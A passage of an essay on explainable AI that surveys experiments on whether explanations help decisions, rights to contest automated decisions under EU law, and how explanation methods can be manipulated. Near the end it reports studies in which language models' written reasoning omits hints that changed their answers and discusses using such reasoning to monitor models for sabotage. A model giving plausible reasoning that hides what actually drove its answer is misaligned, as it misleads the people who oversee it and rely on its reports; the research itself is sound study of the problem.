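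Real doctors need help, and Guo and colleagues describe how an explanation might help them. A *misinformed* agent sees a noisy version of the inputs, like the doctors who overlook shadows, and may find an explanation easier to use than the X-ray. A *misoptimizing* agent has the right beliefs but chooses erratically, and an explanation may help her judge whether to go along with the model. An *uninformed* agent knows nothing about how the inputs or the predictions relate to the disease, so only an explanation that directly states something about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is right, can help her.

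The proof assumes that the recipient already has the model's inputs, but the people a decision affects often don't. The applicant whose file contains the debt of someone with the same name, for example, doesn't know what the bank has recorded. Suppose that 2 per cent of refused applicants have such an error in their files, that an appeal takes time and trouble worth 5, and that it gains 100 if there is an error and nothing otherwise. Without an explanation, appealing is worth 2 − 5 = −3 on average, so she shouldn't. If the bank's letter states the debt figure, she can appeal only when it is wrong, which is worth 0.02 × 95 = 1.9 on average, so even an ideal applicant would want the letter.

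The ideal agent also knows how the inputs are related to the disease. A scientist who studies a model to find out what the disease is related to lacks this knowledge, so the result doesn't show that explanations are useless to her.

### Results without human participants

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to four tasks. In two of them, no people took part.

The biopsy task used chest X-rays and hospital records, and blood tests identified which patients had a heart problem. With a score of 0.5 for not operating, the theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline, so explanations had some room to help. For an ideal agent with only an explanation and no X-ray, LIME, SHAP and similar past cases were each worth much less than 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the information from the X-ray.

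They had no record of which patients doctors would have chosen for a biopsy, so they generated "human decisions" by applying a rule to radiologists' reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. Taken literally, this means that the decisions contained almost no information that would change what the ideal agent did. This may well be due to the rule rather than the radiologists.

In the other task, Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. An auditor then had to work out which kind of comments one of the models had learned from. The auditor saw a text, the model's continuation of it, and descriptions of up to five features that a sparse autoencoder had found active inside the model. A larger language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the descriptions and acted as the auditor. Descriptions of one or two features made no difference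 to its accuracy, while descriptions of three, four and five raised it by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. This is evidence about how a language model uses such descriptions, and people might use them quite differently.

The proof that an ideal agent needs no explanation doesn't apply to this audit. The auditor wants to know which features are active, and that depends on which model is running. Two models could continue a text identically with different features active inside them. So even an ideal auditor can learn something from an explanation of a model's internals that it couldn't learn from the inputs and outputs.

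### When people and the machine are equally good

The other two tasks come from earlier experiments with people. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had noticed that in studies which found that explanations improved decisions, the machine was much better than the people, and would have done better alone than the two did together. They wanted to know whether explanations help when neither is clearly better and the two together could in principle do better than either alone.

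The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the machine was about as accurate as the participants. In the basic condition, participants saw the machine's answer and its confidence. Other participants also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

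On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right and the machine got 84. People who saw the machine's answer and its confidence got 89, better than either alone. Also highlighting the words behind the answer made no significant difference (88 per cent). The other two tasks gave the same result, and explanations written by one of the researchers did no better than LIME's.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the machine's answer made people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, explanations helped when the machine was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

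In their reanalysis of the two review tasks, Guo and colleagues estimate the behavioural value of the explanations at between −0.02 and 0.01. They say they could have predicted this with their measures before anyone ran the study, because the explanations contained little information that was not already in participants' own decisions.

A larger review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments on teams of people and AI. About half of the results came from teams that had explanations, and according to Guo and colleagues' summary, the explanations did not significantly improve decisions. On average, the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the machine and to lose when the machine was better.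 *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to keep this kind of review up to date, puts the average shortfall at 0.35.

These shortfalls don't measure the effect of explanations. A team may do worse than the machine alone and still do better than it would have without an explanation, as happened in the next experiment.

### Random highlights

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by paid online workers. A simple classifier got 87 per cent right. Each participant judged 20 reviews, and each condition had 80 participants.

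| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 51.1% |
| the machine's answer | 61.9% |
| its answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| its answer and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| its answer and a statement that it is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

In another condition, the heatmap highlighted words at random. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues estimate that real heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.13), similar reviews by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11), and random heatmaps by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). These gains seem to be relative to people who saw only the machine's answer.

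The hardest case for the fifth view is an explanation that improves people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined highlights that do this. Lai and Tan's random heatmaps did it in practice, improving decisions about two thirds as much as the real heatmaps.

A short calculation suggests what happened. Suppose someone goes along with the machine on a share t of the reviews, whether or not it is right. Her accuracy will be

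0.87t + 0.13(1 − t).

People with the real heatmap agreed with the machine 78.7 per cent of the time. Agreeing that often, regardless of whether the machine was right, would give an accuracy of 71.2 per cent, and their actual accuracy was 72.5. People with the random heatmap agreed 73.4 per cent of the time, which would give 67.3, and their actual accuracy was about 69. So nearly all of the benefit could have come from people deferring to a machine that was much better than they were, without learning anything from the highlights.

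Other results support this. Telling participants that the machine was only 50 per cent accurate made them follow it more often than telling them nothing about its accuracy. People in every condition followed the machine somewhat more when it was right, but the difference was statistically significant with random heatmaps and not with real ones.

Deference would also explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. Their machine was no more accurate than the participants, so participants had little to gain by following it more often.

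Someone who holds the fifth view could reply that Guo and colleagues ask what an explanation is worth, not whether it is correct, and that a false explanation can still lead to a better decision. This reply is consistent, but it leaves the question of correctness to the other views.

A more useful reply is to compare explanations with a placebo, as researchers do in drug trials. The real heatmap's value would then be its advantage over the random one, or about 0.03. The two intervals overlap so much that the accuracy figures alone don't establish even this advantage. (Lai and Tan did find that people followed the machine significantly more often with real heatmaps, but that is a measure of deference.)

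One could also object that the experiment tested too narrow a set of decisions. If the machine had been right about only 40 per cent of the reviews, the same extra deference would have made people less accurate. A hospital choosing an explanation tool wants one that helps doctors use good models and resist bad ones, so it should test the tool on both. Random highlights would fail that test because they look the same whether the model is good or bad, but a correct explanation could pass. This seems to me the best defence of the fifth view. It also gives correctness a role, because an explanation has to reflect something true about the model to be useful across many different decisions.

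The random heatmaps also raise two problems for Guo and colleagues' theory. The limited agents in their theory change their behavior only when they have evidence for doing so, but the participants changed theirs because of meaningless highlighting. Guo and colleagues also claim they could have predicted that explanations would fail in the review tasks, because those explanations contained so little information. But random highlighting presumably contains little information too, and it raised accuracy by 0.07.

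### Whether people must be able to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a different reason why explanations so often fail. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the machine's answer, and that most tasks make verification difficult whatever the explanation.

For example, if a program classifies 8,633 as not prime and shows that it equals 89 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying. But if a program labels a hotel review as fake and highlights the word "my", the highlight barely helps the reader judge whether the label is right.

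Guo and colleagues disagree. They say verifiability amounts to usefulness only if the explanation directly reveals the answer, and that equating the two ignores how explanations, predictions and inputs are related. A warning that a model is unreliable for a certain kind of patient may prompt a doctor to give more weight to her own observations, even though it doesn't verify any diagnosis.

Guo and colleagues are right that an explanation can help without settling whether an answer is correct, because evidence that makes the answer somewhat more or less likely to be correct is often enough to change a decision. But they are wrong to suggest that verification requires an explanation to reveal something new. The factors of 8,633 have no value for an ideal agent, who could have worked them out herself, but they let the rest of us replace a tedious search with one multiplication. This fits Guo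 and colleagues' own account of how explanations help people who fall short of that ideal.

The two sides also measure success differently. Fok and Weld ask whether a person and a machine together can do better than either alone. The heatmaps for hotel reviews failed by that standard, since people with heatmaps got 72.5 per cent right and the machine alone got 87. Guo and colleagues would count the heatmaps as a success because people did better with them than without. A hospital that could let the machine decide should care about Fok and Weld's standard, but Guo and colleagues' standard is more useful to one that must leave the decision to a doctor for legal or ethical reasons.

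Some evidence suggests that checking matters. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations when they described their methods, but only 17 said they used them to check the machine's reasoning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Human–AI teams with explanations tended to outperform both the human alone and the AI alone if participants also found out whether their decisions had been right. Without that feedback, they tended not to. People may need it to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers.

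The reanalysis treats this finding as tentative and calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. Bansal and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Their participants learned after every question whether they had been right, and teams of a person and an AI did better than either alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

### Explanations with no decision attached

People want explanations for many purposes besides making a particular decision more accurately. Bansal and colleagues mention teaching, creative work and legal requirements, and some of their participants used the highlights to read faster. Speed is easy to include in a utility function, but other purposes are harder to include.

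Guo and colleagues can account for someone who only wants accurate beliefs by treating the belief itself as the action. They would score it with a *proper scoring rule*, under which nobody can expect a better score by misreporting what she believes. One such rule gives a score of 1 − (p − s)², where p is the stated probability of illness and s is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. If an explanation raises a doctor's stated probability from 0.6 to 0.8 for a patient who is ill, her score rises from 0.84 to 0.96. The same explanation would be worth nothing in the biopsy task, because she would operate either way.

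But a scientist can correctly believe that a patient is ill without understanding why. Guo and colleagues could make the cause of the illness the unknown state and score her on whether she identifies it. They could calculate that score, however, only for cases where somebody already knows the cause, which rules out the discoveries that scientists hope to make.

An evaluator must also choose whose decisions to count. The bank's false letter about income has negative value if the evaluator counts the applicant's decisions, but it may score very well if the evaluator measures only how few complaints the bank gets. The mathematics allows the bank to choose the second measure.

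Sometimes an explanation reveals that the score was wrong. Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* presents the framework to a general audience, and one reader replied with an imaginary case. An AI counsellor advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the physics department mistreats women. She is indignant and enrols anyway. If the evaluator scores only her expected regret, the explanation has made her decision worse. But she cares about more than regret, and she couldn't have acted on her other values without knowing the reason for the advice. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should account for the value of explanations when researchers may have specified the decision problem wrongly. She adds that few XAI researchers seem to have such cases in mind, and that most have trouble stating a clear goal even where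 a simple score would do.

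## Sixth view: an explanation owes people reasons they can contest

On the sixth view, people affected by a decision are entitled to reasons they can examine and challenge. Suppose the refused loan applicant understands the bank's letter perfectly, and the letter can't improve any decision she has left to make. She may still think the refusal was wrong, and on this view the bank owes her reasons she can dispute.

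### Three questions in one "why"

When she asks the bank "Why did you refuse me?", she could be asking for three different things:

- *Causes* are whatever produced the decision. The debt figure in her file lowered her score to 0.48, and the bank requires 0.60.
- *Motivating reasons* are the considerations for which someone made the decision. The credit officer refused her because he believed that she owed too much to repay another loan.
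- *Justifying reasons* are facts that really do count in favour of the decision, whether or not anyone thought of them. If she couldn't afford the repayments, that would be one.

If the debt in her file belongs to someone else with the same name, the wrong figure still caused the refusal, and the officer still refused her because of what he believed about her debt. But his belief was false, so it doesn't justify the bank's refusal.

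Someone can also make the right decision for a bad reason. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a person deciding whether to give money to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying is a reason to give, and someone who gives only to look good doesn't respond to the situation as she should. Likewise, a bank that refuses a man a loan because of his ethnicity wrongs him even if he could never have repaid it. If he learns only the justifying reasons, he can't discover that the bank refused him because of his ethnicity.

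Many causes of a decision are not reasons of any kind. The random numbers that training started from may have lowered an applicant's score from 0.61 to 0.59, but that was not anyone's reason for refusing him, and it doesn't justify the refusal.

People may want to contest how a system was built as well as how it handled their own case. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines that a hiring algorithm rejects a competent candidate called Nora. Nora wants a true answer, not just one that makes sense of what happened. Kasirzadeh lists several questions she could be asking, including which of her features caused the rejection, what role the training data played, and what the algorithm was designed to optimise. If replacing staff is expensive, the company may have defined a good employee as one who stays a long time. Nora could reasonably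 object to that definition, but she would not learn of it from a list of the features that counted against her.

### The case for owing people reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation in 2022. She argues that when an institution has power over people, they need explanations to look after their own interests, which she calls informed self-advocacy. If the applicant knows beforehand that the bank counts debt, she can pay some off before she applies. If she learns afterwards that debt counted against her, she can object that the figure is wrong or that the rule is unfair.

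In the same year, Kevin Baum and colleagues argued that the person who makes the decision needs reasons. Suppose the credit officer would lend to someone, but the model recommends refusing. If he follows the model without knowing the reasons to refuse, it is hard to hold him responsible for the result. They conclude that the system should give him reasons he can weigh against his own.

The philosopher John Zerilli defends explanations that leave out how a network computes its outputs. We usually explain people's actions by their beliefs and aims, without knowing anything about their neurons, and he thinks similar explanations can be appropriate for AI.

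*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) opposes this view, arguing that a general right of this kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. It would be poorly targeted, for example, if the worry is that the bank discriminates against women, because an auditor who compares thousands of the bank's decisions would protect them much better than thousands of letters would. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest where the fault lies in one person's case, like the stranger's debt in our applicant's file.

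### Whether a model has reasons to give

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (Graff 2025) argues against Zerilli, and against Baum and colleagues, who hold that XAI can show a model's reasons for its outputs. Philosophers' views about what it is to explain a decision by someone's reasons fall into two main families, and Graff argues that neither fits XAI.

*Causal or dispositional* views hold that a person's reasons depend on states that cause her decision or dispose her to make it. When the credit officer refuses someone over debt, he has a belief about the debt and takes it to count against lending. A network has internal states that cause its outputs, but Graff finds it unclear how these could amount to taking anything to count for or against a decision. Similarly, a thermostat turns off the heating at 20 degrees without judging that the room is warm enough.

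On *interpretative* views, a reason explanation shows why a decision seemed good from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why debt matters to the decision-maker, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. The credit officer can reply that people with large debts tend to default and that the bank needs its money back. A SHAP value of −0.20 for debt doesn't explain why debt matters, and the loan model has no concern about getting the money back.

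Graff concludes that XAI outputs are better understood as causal explanations, and that people may rely on a model too much if they think it has reasons.

This seems right about the loan model, but it doesn't refute most of the sixth view, because the applicant can demand reasons from the people who run the bank, who do have concerns and beliefs. A developer can find out what lowered her score, and a manager can defend lending on that basis. She needs the developer's answer to dispute the figure, and the manager's to argue that a student loan with tiny repayments shouldn't count as heavily as credit-card debt.

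Graff's claim is compatible with Peters's argument in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that XAI can provide public justificatory reasons for the outputs of opaque systems used in science. These are reasons for people to accept an output, and a model can supply evidence for them even if it had no reasons of its own.

Some researchers argue that we should accept simplified reasons from AI because we accept them from people, whose decisions are just as opaque. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* replies that people who give a reason for a decision tend to regulate their later conduct to fit it. If the credit officer tells our applicant that debt was the obstacle, he will feel some pressure to lend to her when she returns without the debt, and to treat the next applicant in the same way. A program that generates explanations after the fact does nothing to make the model's later decisions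 fit them.

A bank could imitate this by promising to lend to anyone who makes the change its letter recommends. A false letter would then cost the bank money.

### A good reason that played no part

A justification can be sound and still give no information about how a model reached its decision, as in Freiesleben and König's loan example. Suppose our applicant wants to contest a refusal from a bank whose model looks only at postcodes. The model refused her because of where she lives, but the credit officer writes, "Your existing debts are too large for it to be prudent to lend you more." That is true, and any careful lender would agree.

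| Applicant | Debt | Postcode | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our applicant | large | hers | refuse |
| The same person after paying off her debts | none | hers | refuse |
| Someone with the same debts across town | large | another | lend |

The second row shows that she would gain nothing by paying off her debts. The third shows that the bank does not apply its own reason to other people, and she could complain about that if she knew. But she sees only the first row, which is consistent with the letter.

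If she proves that the debts are not hers, the officer can look for another good reason to refuse her, or, if he is conscientious, he may overrule the model. Either way, she won't be able to contest the use of the postcode, which may be a proxy for race.

### When the bank gains from the explanation

The officer in this example might be honest but ignorant. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers explainers with something to gain. It distinguishes *cooperative* contexts, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from *adversarial* contexts, where the giver and the receiver of the explanation have opposing interests. In one of its main examples, a bank refuses someone a loan. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank would like one that nobody can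 challenge.

They argue that the bank can usually get one without lying, because it chooses the explanation method and its settings, the exact model, and the reference data that the method compares the applicant with. The choice of reference data alone can change which input the explanation identifies as most responsible for the decision. Here are SHAP's numbers for our applicant under the original loan model, with two different choices of reference data.

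| Compared with | Income | Debt | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| a typical applicant (score 0.70) | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| someone typical except for owing as much as she does (score 0.53) | −0.08 | 0 | +0.03 |

Both rows are correct. Using the second, the bank could truthfully write, "Compared with people who owe as much as you do, your income lowered your score more than anything else." The applicant would probably start taking extra shifts, as she did after the false letter. An alert examiner would object that a score of 0.53 also leads to refusal, so this comparison can't explain why the bank refused her instead of lending to her. The applicant can't make that objection because she doesn't know the score.

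Bordt and colleagues found plenty of room for such choices in standard datasets:

- On data about diabetes, a linear model and a random forest (which combines many decision trees) agreed on 94 per cent of predictions. SHAP could still explain the same prediction differently for each.
- On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a common kind of black-box model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every person.
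- For a typical person in the same dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.
- On breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of a model trained on random labels.

A bank that is willing to cheat can also build its model to fool the explanation method. LIME and common versions of SHAP run the model on artificial copies of an applicant, many of which are unlike any real person. Suppose the bank wants to hide that its model uses sex. It can add a component that recognises artificial copies and scores them by some harmless feature, while real applicants still get a score that depends on their sex. The explanation will then describe how the model scores the copies and leave out its use of sex. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind. Bordt and colleagues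 think that an examiner could in principle catch explicit attacks by reading the code, but would find it much harder to object to the bank's choice of one reasonable-looking model or setting over another.

Their first conclusion is that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, so post-hoc explanations of it are, to a certain degree, incontestable. This goes too far, because a decision can have many true explanations and other explanations of it can still be false, as the bank's letter about income was. The bank's advantage is that it can choose which true statements to give. A regulator could reduce that advantage by fixing the question and the comparison in advance, as defenders of the second view already recommend.

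The other conclusion is that explanations are useless to an examiner. To check them, she has to be able to run the model, and then she would do better to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model for discrimination herself. Such testing is a good way to look for discrimination, but it won't uncover an error in one applicant's file.

Bordt and colleagues say that if a society refuses to leave the bank any discretion, it must forbid black-box models for such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. They expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in adversarial settings.

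### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, she must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

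Neither article uses the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, which is part of the introductory text and is not binding in the same way. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues therefore found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR and said that the EU's highest court would have to settle what the law required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has now largely done so in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, and a court in Vienna saw clear signs that this did not match the profile that had led to the refusal. The Vienna court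 asked the Court of Justice what explanation the agency owed her.

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people like CK a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It based this right mainly on the right to contest a decision, because people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons behind it. The agency also had to explain the difference between the rating it reported to CK and the one that counted against her.

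The Court's words "actually applied" require at least a true account of what happened, which implies a notion of correctness close to faithfulness. If the model used only the postcode, a letter about debt would not meet this requirement, however sensible it was. Some legal scholars had read the GDPR differently. Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Bordt and colleagues quote, wrote that data protection law requires a justification of the decision rules rather than an explanation.

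The explanation must be concise and easy to understand as well as true. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment does not specify which counterfactual the agency must choose. More than 100 are available for each person, so an adversarial explainer has a good deal of freedom.

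CK also needed to be able to check what the agency told her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not give her an automatic right to all of this. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Someone independent can therefore examine the evidence even if the person can't. The ruling also meant that Austria could no longer apply its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

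The Court treated errors in the data separately. The opening words of Article 15(1) entitle people to see their data, so they can check it. Our applicant could use this right to find the stranger's debt, but if her file had hundreds of entries, she would still want the explanation to show her where to look.

### What the AI Act adds

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it took on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems. She has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

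Article 86 is not limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help an applicant whose case a credit officer actually considered. Its standard of correctness is less definite than the Court's, however. An account of the system's role can be true or false, since either the officer considered the case himself or he approved whatever the model recommended. But "the main elements of the decision" could mean either the causes of the score or the officer's own reasons for refusing. This wording does not clearly require the bank to explain how the model arrived at 0.48.

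It is also uncertain whether the applicant can use Article 86 yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first set of amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists credit scoring among the systems whose obligations now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. But in Eduverse's copy of the amended provisions on application dates, the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions.

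On its face, then, the right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027. An applicant could answer that the Act already lists credit scoring and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to delay the right. The dates alone don't settle this, so for now the GDPR gives the applicant the safer claim if the decision was automated.

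### A language model's written reasoning

If the bank has a language model assess the application, the model's written reasoning will look much more like a person's reasons than a list of SHAP values does. That reasoning could describe what caused the recommendation, or it could only be a justification for it.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the explanation a language model gives when asked about its output is not really an explanation, because it does not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. The model runs again and generates text that suits the request. This is a strong objection to explanations that come after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model generates the answer partly from it, so the written steps can be among the causes, though other influences may still be missing from the text.

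Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought leaves out influences on its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. They ask the model a question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model chooses C only when the note is present, the note probably changed its answer. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the note.

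In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that hinted at an answer, either by suggesting it in the question or by including examples in which the correct answer was always option A. When the hint pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answer that almost never mentioned the hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test with six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and these rates may not hold for later ones.

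These results show that a chain of thought often leaves out causes of the model's answer. The text may still be partly true, since a model can be influenced both by a hint and by the steps it writes down. Still, the results cast doubt on treating the text as reasons in Graff's interpretative sense. A language model will readily answer when someone asks why debt matters, but Graff requires the answer to be accurate about what influenced the decision-maker.

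Chains of thought can still be informative. Later in 2025, the evaluation organisation METR repeated the hint experiment with clues that a model could use only by working through several steps. The written reasoning almost always included those steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain such results by distinguishing text that rationalises an answer from text in which the model carries out the computation. If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, readers can learn a lot from them about how it reached its answer.

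This is more reassuring for someone who monitors a model for elaborate sabotage than for a loan applicant. A model can mark someone down for a foreign-sounding name without writing out any steps, so its text may discuss income and debt sensibly and never mention the name. The bank would learn more by submitting the same application under different names.

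## Whether trust and debugging need correct explanations

Trust and debugging are two of the goals people most often give for explaining models, and the six views differ on whether either goal needs correct explanations. Defenders of faithfulness think both do. Jacovi and colleagues think an explanation can succeed if nothing its recipient observes contradicts it, and a false explanation is worth having, according to the fifth view, if it leads to better decisions. Experiments can help settle this, because researchers can build a model with a known fault and see who notices it.

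### Trust that depends on the model

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, something specific that a person expects a model to do. She trusts the model to keep a contract if she believes that it can and accepts the risk that it won't. A credit officer may trust the loan model to predict who will repay without trusting it to treat women fairly, so a question about whether she trusts the model needs to specify what she would trust it to do.

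Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. Suppose the credit officer trusts the loan model because its screen looks professional. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good screens and good models, so he may be right to rely on the model. But he would trust it just as much if someone replaced it with a coin toss, so his trust is unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

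*Reliance* is what people do with a model's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines reliance as appropriate if people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. They over-rely when they accept incorrect advice, and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Someone who accepts everything an accurate model recommends will usually do well, even though she isn't telling correct advice from incorrect.

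Given these definitions, raising trust can't be the standard for judging an explanation. Suppose people rate their trust in a good model at 5 out of 7 and their trust in a bad one at 3, and an explanation raises both ratings to 6. Average trust rises by two points, but people no longer know which model to avoid. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues say explanations should increase trust in trustworthy models and distrust of untrustworthy ones.

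Warranted trust doesn't always need an explanation. A patient can trust a doctor because the doctor's reasoning makes sense to her, or because the doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. People can trust a model because of its test results. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further and claims that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interacting with the model as a black box is both. It measures trustworthiness as the subjective probability that the model will keep a contract, given evidence about how it behaves. The claim that interaction is necessary seems too strong, because someone can see from a scoring model's points table, without running the model, that more debt never raises a score.

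But if someone trusts a model because of an explanation, the explanation has to depend on the model in the right way. The program that names debt for every applicant can't justify trust in a working model, because it would also name debt for a broken one.

Depending on the model differs slightly from being correct. A warning light that came on whenever the model was likely to be wrong could warrant trust without explaining anything. A true statement could fail to warrant trust because it was about something irrelevant. Defenders of correctness should therefore limit their claim to cases where people trust a model because of an explanation of how it decides. That trust is warranted only if the explanation is true and bears on what they are trusting the model to do.

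### Explanations that misled people

Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019) used bail decisions to show how easily explanations can create unwarranted trust. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether he would flee or reoffend if released. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. It was a readable set of rules, so they could show it to people directly. They also generated three explanations, each a different set of rules that imitated the model's predictions.

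In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model itself | 100% | yes | no | 9.1% |
| an explanation | 98.9% | yes | yes | 10% |
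| an explanation | 97.3% | no | no | 70% |
| an explanation | 98.2% | no | yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10 and 70 per cent is too large to attribute to chance.

Other facts about a defendant can stand in for race, so rules that never mention race can imitate a model that uses it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the imitation can be perfect. In their example, two inputs always have the same value, and the model uses one while the explanation mentions the other. The explanation predicts every output correctly but is wrong about which input the model uses, so measuring how often the explanation and the model agree can't reveal the error.

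This supports the defenders of correctness, with one complication. The explanation that mentioned all four facts was also partly false, because the model ignored jail terms and missed court dates. Yet students who saw it were as suspicious as those who saw the model. Their trust depended on whether they learned that the model used race and gender, and hardly at all on the explanation's errors about the other two facts.

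Another six students could choose which explanations to ask for, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose the question.

Even a correct explanation doesn't help if people misread it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore income data with SHAP or a readable type of model, to see whether they would notice six common problems. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as people sometimes do when ages are missing. The tools' charts correctly showed that the model's predictions jumped at 38, but only four of the 11 found this suspicious. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation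 clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them scrambled charts in which the least important features appeared as the most important. The model was unchanged, so the survey tested whether people notice an absurd explanation. Those who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment, and few of them voiced any suspicion.

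### Reliance on right and wrong advice

More recent studies have looked at whether explanations help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared people who got advice from an AI with people who also got a written explanation. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its advice into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

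Reliance can improve anyway if the AI is usually right, because people gain more than they lose by following it more often. This is probably how the random heatmaps in Lai and Tan's experiment improved decisions.

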